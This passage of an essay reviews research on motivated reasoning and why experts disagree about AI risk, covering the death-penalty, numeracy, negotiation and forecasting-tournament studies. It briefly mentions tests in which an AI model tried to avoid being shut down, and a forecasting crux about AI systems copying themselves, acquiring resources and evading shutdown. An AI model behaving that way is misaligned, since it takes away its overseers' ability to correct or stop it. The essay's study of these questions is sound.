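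In Kunda's account, directional goals influence what people remember and which arguments they construct. People who want to believe that they will do well academically may recall more of their successes than their failures, and invent theories about why their personality suits them to study. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, without noticing that they have considered only part of what they know. If they can't build one, they have to give up the conclusion. So an engineer who wants AI to be safe can't simply decide that it is, but if the evidence is mixed, she can find plenty to support that conclusion.

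Wanting to be accurate makes people think harder. In one experiment Kunda describes, participants judging what influenced a man's dating decisions used more accurate methods if they expected to date him. But thinking harder doesn't always help. In another experiment, people who expected to have to justify their predictions about someone were more easily swayed by irrelevant information.

A prior belief can have the same effect as a directional goal. A woman who finds an extra million pounds in her bank account will assume that the bank has made a mistake, however much she would like the money. Her wish and her expectation conflict, so we can tell that she is relying on her expectation. Usually the two agree. A man who has built his career on warning about AI expects the next safety test to go badly, and may also gain something if it does. If he believes a bad result too readily, either his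 expectation or the possible gain could be the reason. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s argued that the existing experiments on motivated reasoning could be explained by prior beliefs instead, and that some theorists came to think the dispute couldn't be settled.

### The death penalty experiment

The classic experiment comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 undergraduates, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and showed each of them two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Each student saw one study that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't. The researchers varied which method produced which result among the students, so that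 the quality of the methods couldn't explain which study a student preferred.

Supporters and opponents both thought the study that favoured their own side was more convincing and better conducted. They also said reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinions. The same mixed evidence had apparently driven them further apart, an effect psychologists call attitude polarisation.

Later researchers confirmed that people judge evidence more favourably when it supports their views, but they found much less polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies for *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* and found polarisation over the death penalty when they asked people how their opinions had changed, but not when they compared opinions measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that real polarisation happens but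 is infrequent. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign in three large survey experiments that people's opinions hardened when they read evidence against them.

If AI risk is similar, mixed test results would probably leave the worried and the unworried about as far apart as before, with each side finding fault with the results it didn't like.

### Skin cream and gun control

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who are good at handling evidence are less biased. They first used word problems to measure the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill with numbers and habit of using them carefully. Then they gave each person a small table of results from an invented study and asked what the results showed.

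Some people saw a study of a new cream for skin rashes, and others saw a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the gun-control problem with these figures (the percentages are added here):

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
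| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the table is evidence that gun control reduces crime. But many people compare only 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that it increases crime. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. They also swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer without changing the arithmetic.

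Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. The most numerate tenth did much better than everyone else in the skin-cream version, with 75% correct, but only 57% of them were correct in the gun-control version. Numeracy helped liberal Democrats when the correct answer was that the ban had reduced crime, but barely helped them when the correct answer was that it had increased crime. For conservative Republicans, it was the other way round.

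Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more often partisans found the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap was 25 percentage points for people of low numeracy and 45 points for people of high numeracy, so the better reasoners appeared to be more biased. The researchers called this motivated numeracy. They proposed that numerate people accept the quick, wrong answer if they like it, and do the harder calculation only if they don't.

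This became a popular explanation of why clever people can be stubbornly wrong. Either side of the AI dispute could use it, to explain why LeCun's expertise hasn't made him worry or why Hinton's hasn't reassured him. But the 20-point difference between the two groups was uncertain even in the original data, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

### Attempts to repeat the numeracy result

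Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning, but it wasn't stronger among more numerate people. When the researchers made participants consider competing interpretations of the numbers before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose the correct one even when it contradicted their beliefs. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), on Kahan's website, the psychologist Mark Brandt makes the fair objection that this replication had only 66 students, compared with 1,111 adults in the original.

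Persson and colleagues then tested the numeracy result again in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Preregistered means that they published their plan of analysis beforehand, so they couldn't choose a flattering one afterwards. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, some of whom worked on the replication, say in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021) that it didn't successfully replicate the result, while a later review of the evidence classes the outcome as mixed.

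That review appears in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), the most thorough replication so far. Kahan had argued that earlier attempts failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative, so the researchers used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They kept the numbers from the original table but assigned each person to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

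People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. The basic bias therefore appeared again, but numeracy didn't increase it. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the bias was larger in the less numerate half (19 points) than in the more numerate half (2 points), but only about 470 people saw that topic, so the difference could be due to chance.

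Other studies also leave motivated numeracy in doubt. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that people favoured the conclusion they already held, but its evidence on whether numeracy changed this was inconclusive. Numerate participants were better at telling its two invented studies apart. In *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) found that bias fell significantly when they simplified the problem, as we'd expect if Kunda is right that people need some way to justify what they want to believe.

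Studies don't always find even the basic bias. Maguire and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and a disputed drug. Democrats and Republicans did equally well whichever side the numbers supported, despite the bitter political fight over these subjects. A fierce public argument about AI therefore doesn't by itself show that the people in it are misreading the evidence.

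### How an unbiased reader can look biased

The main objection to these experiments, which Kunda's predecessors also faced, is that people who only want to be accurate may still react differently to the same report because they start from different beliefs or trust different sources. James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection in a 2019 paper on climate change, pointing out that in most experiments researchers can't distinguish these people from people who are defending a side. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a similar criticism of the numeracy research, since Democrats and Republicans differ in their beliefs about what gun control does as well as in their loyalties.

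A calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a study of whether AI systems resist being switched off has a 70% chance of being reliable. If it is reliable, its answer is correct, and if it is unreliable, its answer is no better than a coin toss. Three readers have no preference about the answer and differ only in how likely they thought resistance was before they read the study. The table gives the probability each should assign to the study being reliable after reading it.

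| Reader's starting probability that AI systems resist | If the study finds resistance | If the study finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 32% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 32% | 81% |

The first and last readers will each praise the study that agrees with them and doubt the other, as the students did with the death penalty, but neither is biased in doing so. Their starting beliefs may be badly mistaken, and may have come from wishful thinking years ago. The table shows only that their reaction to the new study isn't evidence of wishful thinking.

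These readers would not polarise, however. If each read two such studies with opposite results, the results would cancel out and the readers would return to their starting probabilities. To become more confident, a reader would have to count their doubts about the unwelcome study twice, like the listener who keeps lowering his trust in Maria because of what she says about AI. Lord and colleagues thought this was their students' real mistake.

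Prior belief could also explain the numeracy result. Numerate people might check a table because its apparent answer is surprising, whether or not it is unwelcome. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* examines how a motive is supposed to produce the effect in Kahan's account.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the two explanations by asking people what they believed about an issue before showing them the evidence. They found that political identity still affected people's reasoning, but that reasoning ability didn't increase this effect. They did find fairly consistent evidence that reasoning ability increased the influence of prior beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked about prior beliefs. After they took these into account, agreement with a person's politics still made a difference of about 8 percentage points, and agreement with a person's prior beliefs made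 a separate difference of about 6. The 8-point difference is reasonable evidence of a motive, although some of it could still come from beliefs that a short survey question missed.

### Experiments that assign the motive

A better test is to assign people a motive at random. With enough participants, the groups given different motives will have the same prior beliefs on average, so any difference in their judgements must come from the motive or from what it leads them to do.

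Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran a 1995 experiment based on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. Participants, each representing one side, all read the same case file and predicted what the judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, before trying to negotiate a settlement. When they knew their side before reading the file, those representing the motorcyclist predicted about $19,000 more than those representing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

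So a small financial interest, assigned a few minutes earlier, changed what people sincerely expected a judge to do, mainly while they were reading. Kunda describes a similar result for accuracy goals, in which telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced their biases only if they knew this before they saw the information. This suggests that someone who joins an AI company, or a campaign against one, before studying the arguments is more likely to be biased by joining than someone who studies them first.

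Peter Schwardmann and colleagues found something similar at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. The debaters' own beliefs moved towards their assigned side. Many people in the AI dispute argue one side in public for years, but unlike the debaters, they chose which side to argue.

Another approach is to put everyone in the middle row of the table above. In an experiment published in 2024, the economist Michael Thaler asked Americans factual questions about politically sensitive subjects and had them choose answers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. He then sent them a message that the true answer was higher or lower than theirs, from a source that was equally likely to be honest or lying. An unbiased person would have no reason to trust one message more than the other. But people were more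 likely to trust a message if it favoured their party, and, unlike in the death penalty experiment, their prior beliefs can't explain this.

These experiments are the strongest evidence that motives affect judgement. Most claims about motives in the AI dispute have much weaker support, because critics choose people who already have both the belief and the supposed motive.

### Whether one side is more biased

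Motivated reasoning appears to affect American liberals and conservatives about equally, though many people who accept that it is real assume it mainly affects the other side. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), by Peter Ditto and colleagues, combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each, people judged information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics. The correlation between how well the information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, and about 0.245 overall. On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

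Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this was a false equivalence. They argued that researchers had chosen issues and materials for other purposes, and that these choices tended to hide any difference between left and right. They also argued that much of what Ditto and colleagues called bias was not irrational, because people with different beliefs should judge evidence differently. Ditto and colleagues answered that the experiments covered central political issues and gave both sides similar chances to show bias, and that they had selected the studies least open to the objection about prior beliefs.

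Baron and Jost's second objection matters more for AI. If it's right, the correlation partly measures how much liberals' and conservatives' beliefs differ, and equal correlations don't show that the two sides are equally irrational. Whether one side is more prone to politically motivated reasoning is also still an open question. In a 2022 study, Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston found "little evidence" that either side was. The political scientists Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined that study, and one of their concerns was that liberals and conservatives might differ in numeracy. In Kahan's sample, conservatives had scored slightly higher, by about a third of a question.

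The research on politics can't establish that people who are worried about AI and people who aren't are equally biased, because it covers different groups arguing about a different question. But it also doesn't support the claim that only one side engages in motivated reasoning, so a critic who makes that claim needs other evidence.

### From an average to one person

The correlation that Ditto and colleagues found, 0.25, is fairly typical for social psychology, but it is little help in predicting how any one person will judge information. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for. Here the square is about 0.06, so whether the information was congenial accounts for about 6% of the variation in how people judged it. The other 94% comes from other things, such as people's knowledge, how carefully they read and how generous they are with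 their ratings.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means that about 64% of the time, a randomly chosen person who read congenial information will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read uncongenial information. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

It's even harder to tell whether a motive caused a particular person's mistake, just as it's hard to blame one person's worry on a religious childhood. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people misread a table with an unwelcome answer. If the effect is about 9 percentage points, as in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, and an unwelcome answer never makes anyone more accurate, about 51 of those 60 would also have misread a table with a welcome answer. A critic couldn't identify the other 9.

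To show that a motive misled a particular AI researcher, a critic would need evidence about that person, such as a record of accepting weak studies that support one side and rejecting studies of the same quality that support the other.

But a small bias could still matter, because people form their views of AI from many pieces of evidence over several years. Two readers might both start with a 10% probability that the risk is real and then see twenty reports that are not evidence either way. If one reader treats each report as slight evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and the other treats each as equally slight evidence of safety, the first ends up at 43% and the second at under 2%. The experiments measure single judgements, so nobody knows whether such small errors accumulate in real life or people correct them.

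### The bias blind spot

People are much quicker to notice bias in others than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. When they described various biases to people, the participants said they were less prone to these biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In another study, participants rated themselves better than average on various qualities. The researchers then explained that most people overrate themselves this way, but participants still tended to insist that their ratings were accurate.

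Later work by Pronin and Matthew Kugler suggests why people see more bias in others than in themselves. People check themselves for bias by introspection, and usually find only what feel like good reasons. They can't look into other people's minds, so they judge them by their behaviour and circumstances. This fits Kunda's account, in which people don't notice that their wishes have influenced their search for reasons, so even honest introspection is poor evidence that someone is unbiased.

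This could help explain why people in the AI dispute attribute their own views to arguments and their opponents' to fear, friends or money. For example, a man who works on AI safety remembers the papers that convinced him but attributes an unworried engineer's view to her salary. She remembers her own technical reasons and attributes his view to his social circle. Each may be right about what influences the other, but overlook the other's reasons and the influences on their own view.

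Expertise doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning. Richard West and colleagues found in 2012 that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability were no less likely to have a bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in others more readily than in oneself. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning. He adds that learning about it is humbling, unless motivated reasoning makes us see it only in people who disagree with us.

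### What follows for AI risk

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people a motive and then measured their judgement of AI risk. The experiments described here show that motives can affect judgements of gun control, lawsuits and political news, but they don't measure how much motives affect estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

The effect could be larger for AI because the evidence is mixed and hard to interpret, which leaves people more room to justify whatever conclusion they prefer. It could also be smaller. Kahan and colleagues think that very few factual questions become symbols of group identity, and that people reason well about most of the rest. AI risk may be such a symbol among people who work on AI safety, or in a laboratory whose staff take pride in ignoring doomsayers, but hardly anyone else belongs to a group that expects them to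 hold a particular view on whether machines will develop goals.

Kahan and colleagues also argue that ordinary people have little reason to correct a mistaken belief of this kind. One voter's opinion of climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a voter who expresses the wrong opinion could lose friends. The same is true of most people's opinions of AI. It is less true of people who run AI companies or write laws about AI, because their mistakes could have serious consequences, though they may also have more money and reputation at stake.

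To test the effect of money directly, researchers could give half the participants a small holding in AI companies and the other half an equally valuable holding in something unrelated. Everyone would then read the same papers for and against AI risk, and the researchers would compare the two groups' estimates. To find out whether bias starts during the reading, they could give some participants their shares only afterward. Rewarding accuracy would be harder because researchers couldn't pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. Participants would also have to forecast things that can be checked within a few months, such as the results of the next round of safety tests. Even then, we would learn little from a few hundred dollars' worth of shares about how someone with a $30 million holding reasons.

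So far, the research supports being cautious about how people weigh evidence on AI, including people who are worried, people who aren't, and anyone who explains either group's beliefs by their motives. It doesn't justify concluding that a particular person's reasoning is motivated, or raising or lowering an estimate of the risk.

Simply resolving to be fair doesn't seem to help much. Kunda lists a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston among those in which telling people to be accurate failed to remove a bias. The researchers repeated the death penalty experiment and told some students to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Those students were much less biased than those told only to be objective.

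A reader can do the same with evidence about AI. When a test finds that a model tried to avoid being shut down, a reader who is not worried about AI and calls the test artificial can ask whether she would have said so if the model had complied. A worried reader who finds the test convincing can ask whether he would have trusted it as evidence of safety if the model had complied. Someone who attributes a colleague's alarm to her friends can ask whether he would accept that explanation, on the same evidence, for a colleague who agrees with him.

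## What research on expert disagreement shows

Most experiments on motivated reasoning tested ordinary Americans on political questions. A few researchers have instead studied the specialists who disagree about AI, by surveying them, having them argue with one another for weeks, and examining how their communities recruit and raise money. They have learned a good deal about what divides the specialists, but much less about what caused either side's beliefs.

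### Unfamiliar terms and unworried specialists

Field asked 111 specialists how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a danger can deserve attention and still be smaller than the people warning about it claim.

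The survey also measured familiarity with AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that some aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% said they knew a little, and the other 63% had at most heard the name.

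People who knew less about these ideas tended to worry less. For example, 41% of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

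This is an origin explanation, and a flattering one for people who worry about AI. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge. They presumably learned these terms at work and chose the work because they were worried. Ten such people could produce a correlation across the whole sample even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views.

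The terms also come from a literature written mainly by people worried about AI. Someone who can define a "trine" is more likely than most to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that astronomers reject astrology out of ignorance. A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence.

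Field ran one experiment that bears on whether ignorance keeps people calm about AI. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance were keeping people calm, the warnings should have worried them more than the article did, but Field found no significant difference. This isn't strong evidence either way, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text.

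An unworried critic could argue the reverse, that the most worried respondents may be afraid because they don't understand how the systems work, since they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. This explanation relies on the same kind of evidence, with the same weaknesses. The 77% figure also needs some caution, because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, and they may have been more interested in safety than those who didn't.

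### Eight weeks of argument

Giving people time to learn is a better way to test whether ignorance explains the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has done this twice. The first time, in 2022, it held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

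The blogger Scott Alexander later suggested that many of them had simply not spent long enough on AI. The institute's second project, in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these figures for the two groups (all the estimates are medians):

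| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 specialists | 9 superforecasters and 2 specialists |
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
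| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

After eight weeks the worried group's estimate had fallen only from 25% to 20%, which was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to this fall. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

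The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and the sceptics had spent far longer on the subject than most people who dismiss AI risk ever will. Lack of familiarity therefore can't be the main reason these particular people disagreed. They also didn't disagree much about how capable AI will become this century. They differed over how soon it would be far ahead of people in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

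The sceptics did care about the danger, and several thought a 1% chance of catastrophe would be alarmingly high. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive wouldn't count. The gap might have been smaller if the question had been about permanent loss of human control.

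Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like this would shift their views. Even so, the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, though a surprising answer could shrink it more.

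Part of the disagreement was about what kind of reasoning to trust. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several steps. Such arguments are fragile because the uncertainty in each step compounds. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is only 33%. But one reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the worried group's account of its position began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival requires five things, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, then survival has a 33% chance. The calculation doesn't show whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires many things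 to happen.

Another reader asked whether the worried participants trust long arguments on most subjects or only on AI. If only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. If they trust such arguments on most subjects, they may still be wrong, but they aren't favouring this conclusion. The institute hasn't answered this question, though it would test for bias better than questions about people's childhoods.

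The researchers considered psychological and social causes. The sceptics answered emails promptly and met deadlines, so they may be more conscientious, and some early reviewers of the report guessed that the worried group is more open to experience. Nobody measured either trait, and people who forecast regularly may simply be used to deadlines. The evidence that peers matter is better, because each group's estimates depended heavily on whether people they trusted would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, though conformity could also explain the result.

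This was a small experiment with people chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, helped choose the worried participants, so these eleven estimates may not be independent. The estimates also predate the break-in at Hugging Face by more than three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Readers therefore still can't use track records to choose between the two groups. Even if one group had been more accurate, it isn't clear that it would also be better at judging the risk of extinction by 2100.

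### What speakers disagree about in public

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in people who had never argued with each other. They used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models split each guest's statements about AI into premises and conclusions, filled in premises the guest seemed to take for granted, and compared optimists' arguments with pessimists'.

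Each premise was a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about what causes what, a definition or a value judgement. On existential risk, the researchers compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and judged that 82% had conclusions that couldn't both be true. They then looked for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others. The table compares the shares of each type with those we'd expect if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. (The figures for definitions come from subtracting the others from 100%.)

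| Type of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures, though neither thinks extinction would be acceptable. LeCun argues that AI will advance gradually and that countermeasures will keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says there is no second chance after an existential mistake.

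Values might seem unimportant only because people rarely state them. The researchers tried to allow for this by including unstated premises. When they applied the same method to AI companionship, they found disputes about values, such as whether a conversation with a machine can be as worthwhile as one with a person. Pessimists on the podcast used slightly more premises than optimists, an average of 5.85 against 5.47, which is consistent with the worried group's greater trust in long arguments.

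These results warrant caution because one host chose the guests and language models did nearly all the classifying. Two of the three models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in the debate. However, human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they acknowledge that what people say may differ from their private reasoning. A forecast can be wishful, and someone who wants AI to be safe will probably predict slow progress rather than state that wish. The study therefore doesn't rule out that motives influence what people say. But it does show that the two sides make claims about the world that evidence could eventually confirm or refute, so a critic who explains only the motives hasn't addressed most of the dispute.

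### Inside the AI safety community

How a group works may help explain why its members make similar forecasts. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these sustain one another. For example, a student might join a reading group, get career advice on the forums, take a job at an AI company and read safety papers posted on the same forums.

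Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, which closed later that year when his exchange went bankrupt. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed says that some computer science professors used the fund's grants to take a semester off teaching and saw the money as just another grant. She has also met people in clothes advertising effective altruism who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. People can evidently take the money or enjoy the company without adopting the beliefs.

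A forum post called *A genealogy of AI safety* calculates that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding in about 2023, as Britain, Canada and other countries set up research institutes. If its figures are right, critics who describe AI safety as the project of a few rich donors are out of date.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that many recruits to AI safety had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They tended to read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. People posted research on forums without peer review, and others built on it very quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, these researchers avoided academia's drawbacks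 but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats a warning from Ahmed's study that a community relying so much on trust and reputation may end up thinking alike. It recommends that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it.

These observations are a good reason not to count each member's worry as separate evidence, since people who read the same books and posts may be repeating a common source. But the observations don't show how much the members agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 people in the field, found more division on important questions than an outsider might expect.

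Ahmed and her colleagues also chose to study this community in depth and not its rivals. Any established field has reading lists, jargon, competitive grants and senior people who advise students on their careers. Describing these features of physics would not show whether physicists are right about quarks. To show that the culture of AI safety distorts its members' judgement, a researcher would have to compare it with the culture of, say, a laboratory that treats AI purely as a tool.

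The community's critics have some of the same habits. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday. Jenna Burrell, who edited the issue with Jacob Metcalf, says she looked for papers on power in AI that had not been accepted elsewhere, including one of her own that a conference had rejected. She says the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf thinks some earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of their own community. He may be right, but if so, each community has had trouble getting the other to judge its work impartially.

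### The same causes for true and false beliefs

The sociologist David Bloor argued that researchers should study a scientific community without first deciding whether its beliefs are true. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), he objected to the habit of explaining scientific successes by evidence and logic, and only mistakes by social causes. Someone with this habit would look for a social explanation of why some people still think the Sun goes round the Earth, but not of why astronomers think the opposite.

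Bloor proposed four principles for a sociology of scientific knowledge. It should look for the causes of beliefs. It should be impartial, explaining both true and false beliefs, and symmetrical, explaining both by the same types of cause. It should also be reflexive, explaining sociologists' own beliefs in the same way. He allowed for causes that aren't social, such as experience of the world.

Louis Pasteur's work illustrates the symmetry principle. In the 1860s he argued against Félix Pouchet that microbes don't arise spontaneously from lifeless matter. The historians John Farley and Gerald Geison argued in 1974 that politics and religion had influenced Pasteur, because people in France then associated spontaneous generation with atheism and radicalism. If they were right, a social cause helped produce a belief that biologists now accept. A contemporary who concluded from Pasteur's conservatism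 that microbes must arise spontaneously would have been wrong.

A social explanation therefore can't show by itself that a belief is false. Friends, funding and training contribute to true beliefs as well as false ones, and everyone with a view on AI got some of it from other people. Unless such causes are more common among false beliefs, finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is little evidence against the belief. A critic who accepts Bloor's principle can give a social explanation of why AI safety researchers expect disaster, but must be willing to give the same kind of explanation for why other engineers don't, and for the critic's own belief in the first explanation.

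The philosopher Larry Laudan replied in 1981 that even if a belief's truth makes no difference to how we should explain it, its rationality does. A person who weighs the evidence and a person who copies his friends form their beliefs by different processes, so it would be strange to insist on the same type of explanation for both. Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont later imagined a man who runs out of a lecture hall shouting that a herd of elephants is stampeding inside. Before explaining his behaviour, we'd want to know whether there are any elephants, because if there are, they are the main cause of his belief, and if there aren't, the cause may be psychiatric.

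Bloor's supporters can rightly answer that people learn from teachers and colleagues how to weigh evidence, so good reasoning has social causes too. But some social causes make people's beliefs respond to the facts, and others don't. A laboratory that teaches its students to check for errors and one that punishes them for finding any both influence their students socially, and we should trust the first laboratory's students more. The symmetry principle rules out dismissing a belief merely because it has a social cause. It leaves open whether a particular cause makes people say the same thing whatever the facts are, which someone has to find out by measuring the cause's effect.

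### Measured effects of money and ideology

In a 1998 paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined whether ties to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusions of 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 reviews by authors affiliated with the industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it doesn't, compared with ten of the other 75 (13%). Barnes and Bero also took account of each article's quality, subject and year, and whether it had been peer-reviewed. None of these was associated with the conclusion, but the odds of concluding that passive smoking is harmless were about 88 times as high for reviews by industry-affiliated authors. That estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 16 to 476), but even the bottom of the range is a huge effect.

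Passive smoking is harmful, so these figures show how often each group gave false reassurance, and therefore how much a reader could have learned from it. Affiliated authors said passive smoking was harmless 94% of the time. Even if they would always have said so had it been true, their reassurance would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07. For the other authors, the ratio could be as high as 7.5. A reader who began undecided should have been at most 52% sure that passive smoking was harmless after reading an affiliated review that said so, but could have been up to 88% sure after reading an unaffiliated one.

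The tobacco industry may have changed reviewers' minds, or it may have hired people who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. The difference matters for judging whether anyone was corrupt, but much less for deciding what to believe, because in both cases a review with industry connections could be expected to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

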